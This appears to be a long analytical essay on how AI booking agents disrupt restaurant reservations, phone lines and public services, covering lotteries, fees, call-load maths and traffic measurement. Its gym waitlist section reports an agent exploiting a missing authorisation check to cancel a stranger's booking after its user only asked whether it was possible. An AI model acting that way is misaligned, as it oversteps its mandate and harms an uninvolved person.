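Two American accounts from November 2026 are consistent with this pattern, but neither shows how many bookings agents made. The first is the 90-second sell-out at Julius' Castle in San Francisco, described above. Barmann also mentions complaints about a one-night pizza event the week before at A16, another restaurant in the city. One customer had a table for two in checkout and wrote that everything was gone within two seconds. Most people can't fill in a form that fast, but a popular chef's only night in town would also attract a crowd.

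In New York, Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the restaurant Golden Steer, spoke to the food site Grub Street about bookings made by AI. As Barmann relays it, she finds that they "have the highest likelihood of cancellation and are most prone to errors". One example is a table for five booked for a party of two, which leaves three chairs empty and may mean the restaurant turns away a group that needed them.

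Signorelli sees the restaurant's own bookings, so the quoted remark is better evidence than a page that sold out quickly. But it gives no rate, and staff can most easily recognise an AI booking when something is wrong with it. If agents make 100 bookings and 90 go smoothly, the host may notice only the other ten and conclude that AI bookings usually go wrong. Late cancellations also do more harm, because a restaurant can easily fill a table with a week's notice but may not be able to with an hour's.

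OpenTable reported that its integrations with AI models brought restaurants 17 times more seated diners than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenTable Reports Diners Reached Through AI Tools Spend 20% More* (2026). Without a starting number, we can't tell how many diners that was. The figure also counts only diners who used an official integration and turned up, so it leaves out cancelled bookings and any made by agents clicking through the website.

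### The gym waiting list

In August 2026 an agent took a gym spot from one particular person, without a race for the spot and with hardly any traffic. ABC News in Australia first reported this on August 10, and Sharma (2026) summarised the report the same day in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*. *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (News Radio KOTA, 2026), a reprint of a Fox News column, describes the sequence of events in more detail.

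Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian software company Affinda, asked an AI agent to get him a place in a popular gym class. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and used OpenClaw, the framework that Shapira and colleagues tested. It found that it could book classes well beyond the gym's normal booking window. Later, when Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class, he asked the agent whether it could move him to the top.

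The booking software did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the one who had made it. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's message telling Bird that the system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". The agent had successfully tested this on the person in first place. Bird immediately asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not add the person back. He then had it draft an email reporting the flaw to the software company.

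Bird moved from fourth to third and did not get into the class. The people who had been second and third also moved up one place, so only the person who had been first was worse off. Bird had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tried it on a stranger's reservation. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, published a notice about the case the next day, pointing out that the user had not explicitly approved the removal.

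Because this took only one cancellation request, neither more server capacity nor a rate limit would have prevented it. The gym's software needed to check who sent the request. Unlike an abandoned hold, the cancellation did not reduce the number of places in the class or leave any unused. A person with some technical skill could have exploited the same flaw, but would have had to look for it and decide to use it, and Bird did neither.

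### Deposits, caps and named bookings

Restaurants already have rules against people who book tables to resell them. Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* reports that between April and October 2024, bots and brokers failed to show up at four times the rate of Resy users overall, and cancelled within 24 hours of the meal at twice the rate. These figures are a poor guide to consumer agents, because a reseller who finds no buyer has no use for the table.

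Deposits reduce no-shows, but their effect on spare bookings depends on whether the diner gets the money back. Suppose an agent books a table for two at five restaurants so that its user can choose later. A refundable deposit of $25 a person ties up $250, but costs nothing if the agent cancels the other four bookings in time. Double Chicken Please, a New York bar, charges a booking fee of $2.50 a person. If all five restaurants charged a non-refundable fee of that size, the bookings would cost $25, compared with $5 for one, which might be enough to make the user choose first. A small non-refundable fee can therefore discourage spare bookings more than a large refundable deposit does, though the deposit gives the user a strong reason to make sure the agent cancels.

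Neither charge slows an agent down when slots are released. An agent with stored card details can pay at once, while a person is still looking for a card, so a payment step may even increase the agent's advantage. Charges also create work. Barmann reports that some diners answer a cancellation fee with a multi-page email, written as if by a lawyer, that questions whether the fee is legal and demands a refund.

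A cap on how many bookings or holds each account can have would stop an agent from booking the same restaurant three times when a reply goes missing. For holds, a waiting period would be more effective. If an account whose hold had lapsed could start only one new hold an hour, the ten agents in the earlier example that renew their holds all evening would lock fewer than two slots on average instead of ten. But if the 60 lapses came from 60 different accounts, each account would be within the limit and ten slots would stay locked.

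The airline attackers got around such rules by changing their identities. A diner's agent normally uses the diner's account and real name, so caps should work better on agents than they did on the attackers. This advantage disappears if a site accepts bookings without an account.

With named bookings, the person who turns up must match the name on the reservation. Double Chicken Please checks IDs at the door and stops guests from holding several reservations within a set period. Co-founder Faye Chen says fraudulent reservations have fallen. The bar used the fee, the ID check and the reservation limit together, and Resy was also cancelling suspicious bookings, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

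An ID check makes resale harder, but a diner who used an agent passes it easily. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) points out that a fast booking service could still make money if it had to use its customers' real names, because people who expected to fail to get a slot by themselves would ask it to book for them. The paper is about scalpers, but a consumer agent offers a similar service.

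Keeping the release time secret does not solve the problem either, according to the same paper. Software that watches the page continuously will find new slots before people do, whenever they appear, so secrecy may increase its advantage.

### Drawing lots

Speed stops mattering if the booking system collects requests for a while and then assigns slots by lottery. Hakimov and colleagues developed such a system after the German Foreign Office asked for help. Its consulate in Beirut was receiving many visa requests from Syrian refugees. Open appointments disappeared almost immediately, yet many of the people booked never came. Scalpers were filling the calendar with invented names. When they found a customer, they cancelled an invented booking and instantly rebooked the slot under the customer's name. Some customers at German consulates paid up to $500.

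Under the alternative system, applicants have perhaps a day to apply. This is the "deferred system" in the paper and the "batch system" in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021. In the evening, the office gives everyone a slot if there are enough, and otherwise draws lots. A cancelled slot goes into the next day's draw. A scalper can still apply under invented names, but can no longer pass a slot to a customer by cancelling and rebooking it.

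The researchers tested both systems with 240 participants at the Technical University of Berlin, in 40 groups of one scalper and five appointment seekers. Every round had four slots, and either three or five of the seekers took part. A slot was worth a random amount to each seeker, between 50 and 100 points. The scalper could stay out, or pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. Under first come, first served, the scalper could book before anyone else. Under the lottery, the scalper could submit up to ten million applications, and each seeker only one. Each group played 40 rounds in blocks of five, with two blocks for each combination of system and demand.

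The results below come from the second time, when everybody had experience of both systems.

| Result | First come, first served | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Scalpers who entered, five seekers | 79% | 20.5% |
| Scalpers who entered, three seekers | 47% | 7.5% |
| Scalper's average profit per round, five seekers | 22.8 points | -22.7 points |
| Seeker's average payoff per round, five seekers | 37 points | 69 points |
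| Slots that went to seekers, five seekers | about 90% | about 90% |

The payoffs are adjusted because only four of the five seekers could get a slot. Both systems filled about the same share of slots under high demand, so the seekers gained mainly by no longer paying scalpers. Under first come, first served, they had also refused to buy in about a quarter of the cases where the scalper's price was below what the slot was worth to them.

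Most scalpers returned when first come, first served with five seekers was repeated after the first lottery rounds. This makes it unlikely that they had stayed out of the lottery simply because they had learned to be cautious, even though all groups played the systems in the same order, starting with first come, first served.

The experiment is good evidence that a lottery makes this form of scalping unprofitable, but no consumer agents took part in it. An agent doesn't need to sell its slot or change the name on it, so it avoids the scalper's main difficulty under the lottery. The lottery matters for agents because it gives an application sent in the first second the same chance as one sent six hours later. This follows from the system's design and doesn't need to be confirmed by an experiment.

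The effect is large. Take the 20 tables again, with 200 people booking by hand and 20 diners using faster agents. Under first come, first served, the agents take all 20 tables and the people get none. In a lottery with one entry each, there are 220 entries, and on average the people get

20 × 200/220 = 18.2 tables

The agents' users get the other 1.8. Each has the same 9.1% chance as everyone else and still doesn't have to remember to apply.

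#### Multiple entries

This result depends on the limit of one entry. If each of the 20 agents submits ten entries under different names, the draw has 400 entries and the people can expect ten tables. At 100 entries per agent, the people can expect only 1.8 tables, which is what the agents could expect with one entry each. In the Berlin experiment, scalpers who entered the lottery with five seekers submitted ten or more applications 41% of the time. The scalpers could make it hard for the seekers to get a slot, even though they lost money by doing so.

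An identity check on arrival removes the reason to enter under invented names, since a winning entry under one is useless. According to the summary in the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021), the system is unlikely to work where such checks are too burdensome, as at major sporting events. A restaurant with 50 seats can check a few IDs, though some guests may resent it. Even with real names, four friends who want to eat together can each enter, which gives them roughly four times the chance of a person whose companion doesn't apply. A restaurant could prevent this by asking for every guest's name in advance, but the form would be longer and collect more personal data.

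Agents also make it easy to enter many different lotteries. A user whose agent applies to ten restaurants for the same evening, with a 9.1% chance at each, has a 23% chance of winning at least two tables and would then have to give up all but one. If many users do the same, every draw has more entries and everyone's chances fall. A platform that runs the draws for several restaurants could prevent multiple wins by removing diners from that evening's remaining draws once they win a table. Restaurants on different platforms would need to charge a fee or deposit instead.

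#### Fairness and convenience

A lottery is as likely to give a table to someone mildly curious as to someone who has planned an anniversary around it. Defenders of queues say that waiting reveals who cares most. Scalpers' prices sort people in a similar way, and the experiment shows a small effect. Seekers were ranked by how much they valued a slot, with 1 for the highest. In the rounds with five seekers where all four slots ended up with a user, the winners' average rank was 2.88 under first come, first served and 3.01 under the lottery.

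Agents weaken the argument for first-come, first-served booking. Getting up early to book a table takes effort, which suggests that the diner really wants it, but when an agent does the booking, being first shows little about how much its user wants to eat there. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving more lottery tickets to applicants who have waited longer or have urgent needs. A restaurant could likewise give more tickets to diners who keep losing the draw. Diners could also rank several time slots, and the draw would set the order in which they get their highest-ranked slot still available.

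The main inconvenience of a daily draw is the delay. Under first come, first served, a successful diner has a confirmed table within minutes and can then book a train or a babysitter. With a draw, everyone waits until the evening, when most applicants for a popular restaurant learn that they didn't get a table.

Late cancellations are harder to handle. A passport office can put a cancelled appointment into tomorrow's draw, but a restaurant that gets a table back at 6pm for 8pm the same evening cannot wait that long. It could alert the waiting list and draw among everyone who answers within ten minutes. Agents would all answer in time, but many people would not see the message. Suppose the list has 200 people and 20 agents. If all the agents but only 20 of the people respond, the table is as likely to go to an agent as to a person. A longer window would be fairer but would leave the restaurant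 less time to fill the table.

Most restaurants do not need a lottery on most evenings because they have enough tables for everyone who asks. Faster agents gain no advantage on those evenings, and a draw would only delay confirmation.

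## How automated calls occupy phone lines and staff

A restaurant host who spends three minutes on each call can take at most twenty calls an hour. The small booking site in the overload example could answer 72,000 requests in the same time. Agents that phone restaurants can therefore disrupt them with very few calls.

### From dialling to a booking

Suppose a user wants a table for four on Friday at about 8pm, and the restaurant takes bookings only by phone. The agent looks up the number and dials it through an internet phone service. If it reaches a recorded menu, it chooses an option, and if it is put in a queue, it waits. Once a host picks up, speech recognition turns the host's words into text, a language model composes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Some systems instead use a single model that takes in and produces sound directly, which shortens the pauses. The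 host checks the reservation book, offers a time, and writes down a name and number. According to an internal Meta post quoted in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), Muse gives its user a transcript and a summary after the call.

The call gets harder if the host can offer only 9:15pm. The agent can guess whether its user would accept, ask the user while the host waits on the line, or hang up and call again later, which gives the restaurant a second call to answer. Spoken bookings also lack the unique identifiers that OpenTable uses to catch repeated requests. If the line drops just after the host has written the booking down, the agent can't tell whether the table is booked, and calling again may create a second reservation.

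Calls like this predate the current agents. At its developer conference in May 2018, Google played recordings of its Duplex system phoning a hair salon and a restaurant, and it later built the feature into Google Assistant. The present version, Call for Me, runs on Google's Gemini model. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that Call for Me calls from the user's own number, shows a live transcript and lets the user take over. Only owners of certain Pixel phones in the United States can use it.

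Instinct's agent calls from its own phone, as part of a service that Keverenge identifies as Concierge. A restaurant that calls back may therefore reach the agent instead of the diner. Constantin reports that Instinct's agents can also coordinate plans with one another, which could reduce the number of calls. For example, four friends' agents could agree on a restaurant before one of them calls it.

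Meta had its employees test phone calls made by its AI, Muse, in August 2026 and began offering the feature to Muse users in September. By mid-November, every paying subscriber in the United States could use it, with subscriptions starting at $20 a month, according to *Meta's Muse AI Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Qureshi, 2026). Qureshi lists calling restaurants that don't take online reservations as one use.

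### What a call costs the venue

At a wage of £15 an hour, a three-minute call costs a restaurant 75p in staff time. A booking for four easily covers this, but a call that leads to no booking is a loss, and agents make it easy to place more of those calls. A person looking for a table tonight might ring three restaurants before giving up, while an agent can ring twenty.

Some calls only ask for information. *Yelp's new AI assistant will call restaurants for you* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Yelp's assistant has offered to phone restaurants and text the user the current waiting time, initially on iPhones in the United States. If thirty users ask about the same restaurant on a Friday evening and each call takes a minute, the host spends half an hour repeating much the same answer. Yelp could avoid most of these calls by sharing one recent answer with everyone who asks.

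Agents can also occupy a line by waiting on hold. If a host puts a caller on hold to seat guests, a person will usually hang up after a few minutes and free the line, but an agent doesn't get impatient and may stay on. Bland AI's *meta muse*, a set of instructions for adding a separate phone service to Muse, allows calls of up to 60 minutes, though only one at a time. At a restaurant with a single line, one forgotten call of that length would block every other caller for an hour.

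### The busy line

The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out in the 1910s how often callers find all lines engaged. For a single line, the answer depends on one number, A, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by their average length in hours. The share of calls that find the line busy is

A/(1 + A)

If this share is B and calls arrive at random, the line is also in use for a share B of the time. The fraction of calls that get through is 1 - B, and these calls fill A(1 - B) of each hour. So B = A(1 - B), and solving for B gives the formula.

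Suppose a restaurant gets twelve three-minute calls an hour. Three minutes is 0.05 hours, so A is 0.6 and 37.5% of callers hear the engaged tone. If agents add eight more calls of the same length, A rises to 1 and 50% of callers hear it. Of the twelve people who ring each hour, an average of six fail to get through, up from 4.5.

The host would have trouble noticing that automated calls are keeping people from getting through, because business seems to be picking up. The phone is in use for 30 minutes of each hour instead of 22.5, and the host answers ten calls instead of 7.5. But only six of the ten callers are people, and the host never hears from callers who got the engaged tone.

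The length of the agents' calls matters as much as their number:

| Agent calls per hour | Length of each agent call | A | Callers who find the line busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| 8 | 15 seconds | 0.63 | 38.8% |
| 8 | 1 minute | 0.73 | 42.3% |
| 8 | 3 minutes | 1.00 | 50% |
| 8 | 6 minutes | 1.40 | 58.3% |

The second row shows roughly what happens if the host hangs up on recognising an agent. Hanging up almost eliminates the effect on other callers, provided the agent doesn't ring back, but about five of the eight calls each hour still get through and interrupt the host.

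Unlike the web server's delays, the share of failed calls rises gradually, because the formula assumes that callers who hear the engaged tone give up. In practice, many redial, and if everyone keeps trying until they get through, the line has to carry every call. Twelve three-minute calls an hour then occupy the line for 36 minutes, and a first attempt fails 60% of the time. Twenty calls would need the full 60 minutes, but calls arrive unevenly, so the line is sometimes idle and that time can't be recovered. Eight agent calls an hour, added to the original twelve, are therefore enough to leave some callers unable to get through all evening.

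A second line helps a great deal if a second person can answer it. By Erlang's formula, 10% of callers would find both lines engaged without the agents' calls, and 20% with them. A call-waiting queue replaces the engaged tone with a delay, but the host still has to deal with each call, and people are more likely than agents to give up waiting.

### What British restaurateurs reported

The Bouchon Racine story comes from the Guardian's original report on British restaurants, published on November 28, 2026, four days after Meta launched Muse in the country. 24 Канал's *ШІ-боти почали зривати бронювання в ресторанах, і власники повертаються до телефонів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Guardian's article, adds that after the caller admitted to being a bot, Strauss argued with it and told it never to ring him again. He joked that this was not very satisfying because the bot didn't argue back.

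Strauss learned that he was talking to an AI agent only after he asked. EU rules have required AI callers to identify themselves at the start of a call since August 2026, but Britain is outside the EU. His account is direct evidence that an agent phoned a British restaurant and took up its co-owner's time, but it covers a single call and contains no sign that another customer failed to get through.

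The caller was probably not Muse. On November 13, eleven days before the British launch, Muse could phone only businesses in the United States, and Bland AI's service reaches only American and Canadian numbers. Meta might have extended calling to Britain at the launch, but *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026) points out that nobody has confirmed the bot was Muse. Instinct is another candidate, but in September it had not said whether it operated in Europe. Muse may still have made some of the online bookings that restaurateurs complained about, since it partners with OpenTable and can also use ordinary websites.

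A restaurant could also get a call from a human on behalf of an AI agent's user and have no way of hearing that an agent was involved. In September, Meta tested a "human concierge" for its agent Muse, in which contractors placed some of the calls. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Meta enabled the feature for half its employees. A vice president wrote that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in some tests, more often than the AI. One employee had complained that an insurance company kept hanging up on Muse. Meta withdrew the feature after staff raised privacy concerns.

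Nobody seems to have counted the calls. Business Quarter reports that operators had received automated enquiries by phone and online, but that no comprehensive figures exist for the British industry. Meta's help page, as Kowalski notes, sets a limit of 20 Muse calls a day per subscriber, which gives a rough idea of what is possible. If 1,000 subscribers in one city used their full allowance on the same day, they would place 20,000 calls. Spread over 2,000 restaurants, that is ten each, which few hosts would mind. If the calls went only to the 100 most popular restaurants over ten hours, each would get 20 an hour, as many as one host can answer. Most subscribers surely make far fewer calls, so this is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

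The other people in the Guardian's report were more worried about losing contact with their guests than about busy phone lines. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand, Arlington and The Park in London, said that communication had become impersonal and that his restaurants were gradually returning to a more traditional approach. Diners might find it easier to get the table they want by phoning. A concierge who finds tables for wealthy clients warned of chaos and said that a bot's booking doesn't guarantee that anyone will come. The concern about no-shows is reasonable, particularly before Christmas, but the concierge also sells a service that competes with AI agents.

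Returning to phone-only booking can also tie up the line. If the restaurant in the example closed its online booking page and received twelve more calls an hour as a result, 54.5% of callers would find the line busy, even with no calls from agents. The eight agent calls raised the figure only to 50%. A small restaurant with loyal regulars may still prefer phone booking for the personal contact, but it makes little sense as a way to keep the line free.

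### How Google's calling assistant closed a booking page

An agent can also keep customers from booking without tying up the phone line. In March 2025 Claudia Tomina, who manages a restaurant's online presence, noticed that Google had replaced the OpenTable link on the restaurant's listing with an offer to have Google Assistant phone the restaurant and ask for a table. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hijacks Restaurants Booking System Leading To No Available Reservations* (2025) reproduces her account and describes what happened next.

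The restaurant got more than 1,500 calls a month and didn't answer them. At three minutes each, they would have taken 75 hours of staff time. A recorded message told callers to book online instead. Google Assistant kept reaching this message, and Google eventually decided that it had called too many times. After that, the listing showed no available tables to anyone who tried to book through it. Tomina switched off the calling feature, hoping the OpenTable link would return, but the listing then said that the restaurant was not accepting reservations through Google.

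Customers lost access because Google's system treated its failure to reach a person as a lack of tables and showed that conclusion to everyone who used the listing. If the Assistant had been calling for a single diner, only that diner would have gone without a table. The volume of calls did no damage in this case, since a recording answered them. Customers who used the listing were still turned away after Google stopped calling, whereas an overloaded phone line recovers once the calls stop.

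A stricter limit on calls would have made things worse, because Google would have given up sooner. The system needed to distinguish "no tables" from "no answer" and show the OpenTable link in the second case. It could also have used the recorded message, which told callers where to book. A current agent built on a language model should easily understand that message, but it can still make the same mistake if its instructions allow only the results "booked" and "unavailable".

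The only evidence is one manager's post with screenshots, which doesn't show how many bookings the restaurant lost. Diners could still book directly on OpenTable. But the same thing could happen to any restaurant that doesn't answer its phone. The owner might not find out, because a customer who sees no free tables has little reason to complain.

### Callers who need an agent and venues that have one

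Phone-only booking has always excluded some people. A deaf diner can't ring Bouchon Racine at 11am without help, and the call is also difficult for someone who stammers, speaks little English or works a shift with no breaks. An agent may be their only convenient way to get a table. A live transcript, like the one in Google's Call for Me, lets a deaf user follow the conversation and correct it. There are no figures on how many users of calling agents are in this position, and most may dislike phoning.

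Qureshi reports that receptionists increasingly hang up as soon as they realise they are speaking to an AI. This is understandable, since it frees the line within seconds, but restaurant staff can't tell diners who had no other way to call from those who could have used the website, so they turn away both. Telling the agent where to book online takes only a little longer. A restaurant without online booking could ask agents to ring in the afternoon, when the host has time for them.

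Restaurants can also answer calls with software. HospoHub's *AI for Missed Restaurant Calls* (2026) compares nine assistants for the American market that take reservations, answer questions about menus and opening hours, and pass difficult calls to staff. Prices start at $249 a month for Yelp Host and $399 for Slang AI. If staff cost $20 an hour, a three-minute call costs $1, so Yelp Host pays for itself at about 250 calls a month. Tomina's restaurant, with 1,500 calls a month, would save money, but a neighbourhood bistro that gets five calls a day, or about 150 a month, would not.

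An automated assistant can talk to many callers at once, so few of them hear an engaged tone. Suppose it handles sixteen of the twenty calls an hour in the example and passes four to the host. That makes A 0.2 for the host's line, and one in six of the callers the assistant passes on finds the host busy. But callers have to talk to a machine, which King's restaurants are trying to get away from.

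When an agent rings one of these assistants, two programs exchange a date, a time and a name by speech. The call takes none of the host's time, but that means agents have no reason left to limit their calls. The assistant also needs up-to-date information. HeyGuest, an assistant for restaurants, connects to OpenTable's live availability to let guests book, change or cancel a table, according to Restaurant Online's *HeyGuest partners with OpenTable* (2026). An agent with its own connection to OpenTable could make the same booking without a call.

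## Measuring the disruption and tracing its cause

A platform's engineers can see servers slow down, a restaurant's host hears the phone ring, and a diner sees a page with no free tables, but each sees only part of the disruption. The figures they collect also change for reasons unrelated to agents.

### Servers, slots and staff time

| Measure | What it leaves out | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
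| Response time | People who gave up before the page loaded | A slow database query or a flash crowd |
| Error rate | Pages that load but wrongly show no tables | Automatic retries |
| Downtime | Slowness short of an outage | Faulty software updates |
| Look-to-book ratio | Bookings that nobody turns up for | A restaurant with few tables left to sell |
| Abandoned holds | Whether anyone else wanted the slot | An awkward payment form |
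| Cancellations | Whether the restaurant refilled the table | Illness or bad weather |
| Busy calls | People who book elsewhere without ringing | One person redialling |
| Staff minutes on the phone | Whether the call brought in a booking | Longer questions from ordinary guests |

Averages can hide the worst cases. If 95 of 100 pages load in 0.2 seconds and the other five take ten seconds, the mean response time is 0.69 seconds, even though no page loaded in that time. Engineers therefore also track the slowest few per cent of page loads.

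The error rate depends on whether the platform counts attempts or searches. If half of all attempts fail at random and the software retries a failed search up to three times, the error rate per attempt is 50%, but only one search in sixteen still fails after the last retry. The rate per attempt therefore overstates how many diners fail, but the rate per search doesn't show how long they waited.

Downtime figures count every minute equally. A site that is available 99.9% of the time can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A 90-second outage uses about 3% of that allowance, but the San Francisco tables sold out in 90 seconds.

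The look-to-book ratio, the number of searches per booking, can improve when agents do more damage. A restaurant with 10,000 searches and 40 bookings a day has a ratio of 250. If agents double the searches, the ratio rises to 500, but it would also reach 500 if bookings fell to 20 because the restaurant was nearly full. If the agents also make 40 spare bookings and cancel them later, the ratio falls back to 250. The ratio works better for individual accounts, since few people search thousands of times without booking anything.

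A booking platform could count how often a customer asked for a slot that was locked by a hold that later lapsed. This excludes abandoned holds that inconvenienced nobody. A phone company can count calls that got a busy signal, but it should also count callers, because one person who redials five times adds five calls to the total.

### Customers who would otherwise have been served

Venues and diners most want to know how many customers could not book because of agents. None of the measures above gives this number, because it depends on what would have happened without agents.

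In the earlier example of 20 tables and 220 diners, 200 people go without a table whether or not anyone uses an agent, so counting disappointed diners does not measure the agents' effect. If 20 diners use fast agents, they gain about 18 tables that would otherwise have gone to the other 200, but the restaurant is full in either case.

A table left empty by a no-show is a different loss. If three of the agents' users fail to turn up, and one diner would have failed to turn up without the agents, then the agents caused two extra empty tables. Counting all three no-shows would overstate the effect, and it would be missed entirely if the restaurant reported only that the evening sold out.

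### The evidence from public services

The broadest evidence on this kind of strain comes from government services, but it lacks such a comparison. Schmitz and colleagues searched 13 areas of government, from benefits to courts, in 12 countries. They used a language model with web access to propose 2,288 services that might be under strain, then used further model calls to research the candidates and criticise the results. Schmitz checked by hand every case the model recommended including or removing.

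To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement by officials or a reputable source linking the change to AI. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions, and the public statement requirement excluded the most candidates.

Officials themselves linked the strain to AI in 58 of the 84 cases. In 87% of cases, the strain came from text that took little effort to produce with a language model. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. For example, some German social courts attribute much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

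The paper argues that officials in so many places are unlikely to all be wrong. But they may all have adopted the same popular explanation. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and in some of those the figures started rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The paper therefore makes no causal claim, and it calls the strain so far moderate.

According to the paper, saved effort is only one of the causes. Agents can fill in forms and handle the follow-up calls that people dread, but they can also discover benefits that a person didn't know about. They can make a claim more likely to succeed too, which gives people more reason to submit one. Companies that file claims for a share of the payout also have a commercial reason to use agents. The paper also lists agents' ability to check repeatedly for news of a case, which is much like watching for a free table.

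The same method would probably miss booking agents. Officials notice AI-written letters because the text looks unusual, but as Schmitz and colleagues point out, a short structured form may look identical whoever fills it in. A booking form has fields for little more than a date, a time, a party size and a name. The lack of similar cases from restaurants is therefore weak evidence that agents make few bookings.

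Governments responded explicitly in 56% of cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, mostly for a single step such as sorting public comments. They made small changes to the service in 13 cases and added obstacles in 14. Japanese authorities, for instance, blocked consultation submissions from certain internet addresses. According to the paper, fees, identity checks and caps should stop most flooding, and an office can introduce them quickly. But they deter people who are poor or less used to computers. Redesigned services with structured forms and digital identity avoid much of this problem, but can take years to build. The paper recommends that governments check now which services are exposed, add digital identity to those, and clarify which restrictions would be legal.

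Appointments at public offices resemble restaurant bookings more closely than court claims do. A court can decide a claim months late, whereas an unused passport appointment or restaurant table is lost. The main difference is that a diner can eat somewhere else, while a person who needs a passport usually has no other office to go to. In many jurisdictions it is also illegal to charge for welfare applications. Spare bookings are easier to catch at public offices than at restaurants, because most people need only one appointment and have to bring identification.

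### How much traffic agents cause

Network companies publish figures on automated traffic, but most of that traffic doesn't come from agents that could book a table. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* reports that automated traffic passed half of all webpage requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026 and has since reached nearly 58%. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, includes search engines, monitoring services and crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk) in its count.

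Cloudflare's own writing does not always distinguish agent traffic from other non-human traffic. *Content Independence Day, one year on* announces that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold" but supports this with the share of traffic that is non-human. The title of Wheatley (2026), *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, conflates the two in the same way. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) is more careful and calls agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic.

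In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker describe Cloudflare's current categories. A training crawler collects text to train a model, a search crawler builds an index for answering later questions, and an agent acts for a person, usually in real time. The agent category includes both programs that fetch one page to answer a chat question and programs that operate a browser. Checkout on a user's behalf is a separate category, so even an accurate count of agents would not give the number of bookings.

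*Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots, recorded nearly 25 billion AI requests in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the second. Two Meta crawlers sent 12.4 billion of them. Agents that operate a browser sent 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. If a third of the quarter's requests fell in September, browser agents accounted for about 0.7% of that month's AI traffic.

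Muse became fully available on September 22 and sent 29.1 million requests in its first 12 days, or 2.4 million a day, spread over every site DataDome protects. About 500 agents polling all day at the rate reported in the Resy suspension would send as many. This traffic is far too light to slow sites down generally, though a concentrated burst could still overload a small one. In a sample of Muse's requests, about one in fourteen reached a form, but the sample doesn't show how many of these were booking forms.

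Other companies' figures also show that agents make up a small share of AI traffic. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in 2025, roughly an eightyfold increase, but from almost nothing. In December, agents made up 1.7% of AI traffic and training crawlers 74%, according to PPC Land's coverage of the same data. At Akamai, another large network company, AI bot traffic rose by 185 million requests a day that month while agent traffic fell.

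None of these sources has a separate figure for restaurants. DataDome found that travel and tourism received about 15% of browser-agent traffic in early 2026. If that share still held in September, the travel sites on its network together received an average of 3.4 agent requests a second.

Cloudflare, DataDome, HUMAN Security and Akamai all sell bot protection, so they benefit from alarming numbers, but their counts may still be too low. Fortune (2026) explains that detection systems count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern, so they miss agents that imitate people.

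Detection systems can also mistake people for bots. The Next Web cites a University of Bamberg study in which they misfired on 7% to 15% of real traffic. If this means that they flag at least 7% of people as bots, most of the visitors they flag could be human. Suppose a restaurant has 10,000 visitors, 100 of whom are agents. A system that caught every agent and wrongly flagged 7% of the people would flag 793 visitors, of whom 693 would be human. The restaurant would be told that about 8% of its visitors were bots when the true share was 1%.

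### Wikipedia's crawlers

The best-documented case of unintended strain from AI software involves crawlers. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of crawlers collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve from copies stored near them, while crawlers also fetch obscure pages that Wikimedia has to retrieve from its main data centres.

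When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people streamed a long video of a 1980 debate that Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. Some of its connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Crawlers had already used up much of the spare capacity before the surge. A booking platform could fail in the same way if agents raise its everyday load until an ordinary rush of diners overloads it.

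Wikimedia measured this on its own servers and doesn't sell bot protection, so its figures are more convincing than a vendor's. But it had trouble telling bots from people. In October 2025 it reported that much of the unusually high traffic it had counted as human that May and June came from bots built to avoid detection. After it corrected the figures, human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier.

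### Why agents are hard to trace

To trace a request fully, a platform must find out whether a program sent it, which company provides the program, and whose instructions the program was following. Booking platforms often already know the user because diners log in. Resy could suspend an account without knowing which agent was using it.

An agent that runs in its owner's browser has the owner's internet address, login and stored cookies, so it looks to the site like a returning customer on their usual laptop. Only the timing and pattern of its clicks may look odd. Muse is easier to recognise because Meta runs it in a virtual machine with its own browser. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. But an address on one of these networks doesn't show who the agent is working for, and many unrelated programs use the same networks.

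A program can also give its name in each request, but without a signed identity, the name is weak evidence of who sent the request. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's training crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used the name of ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users.

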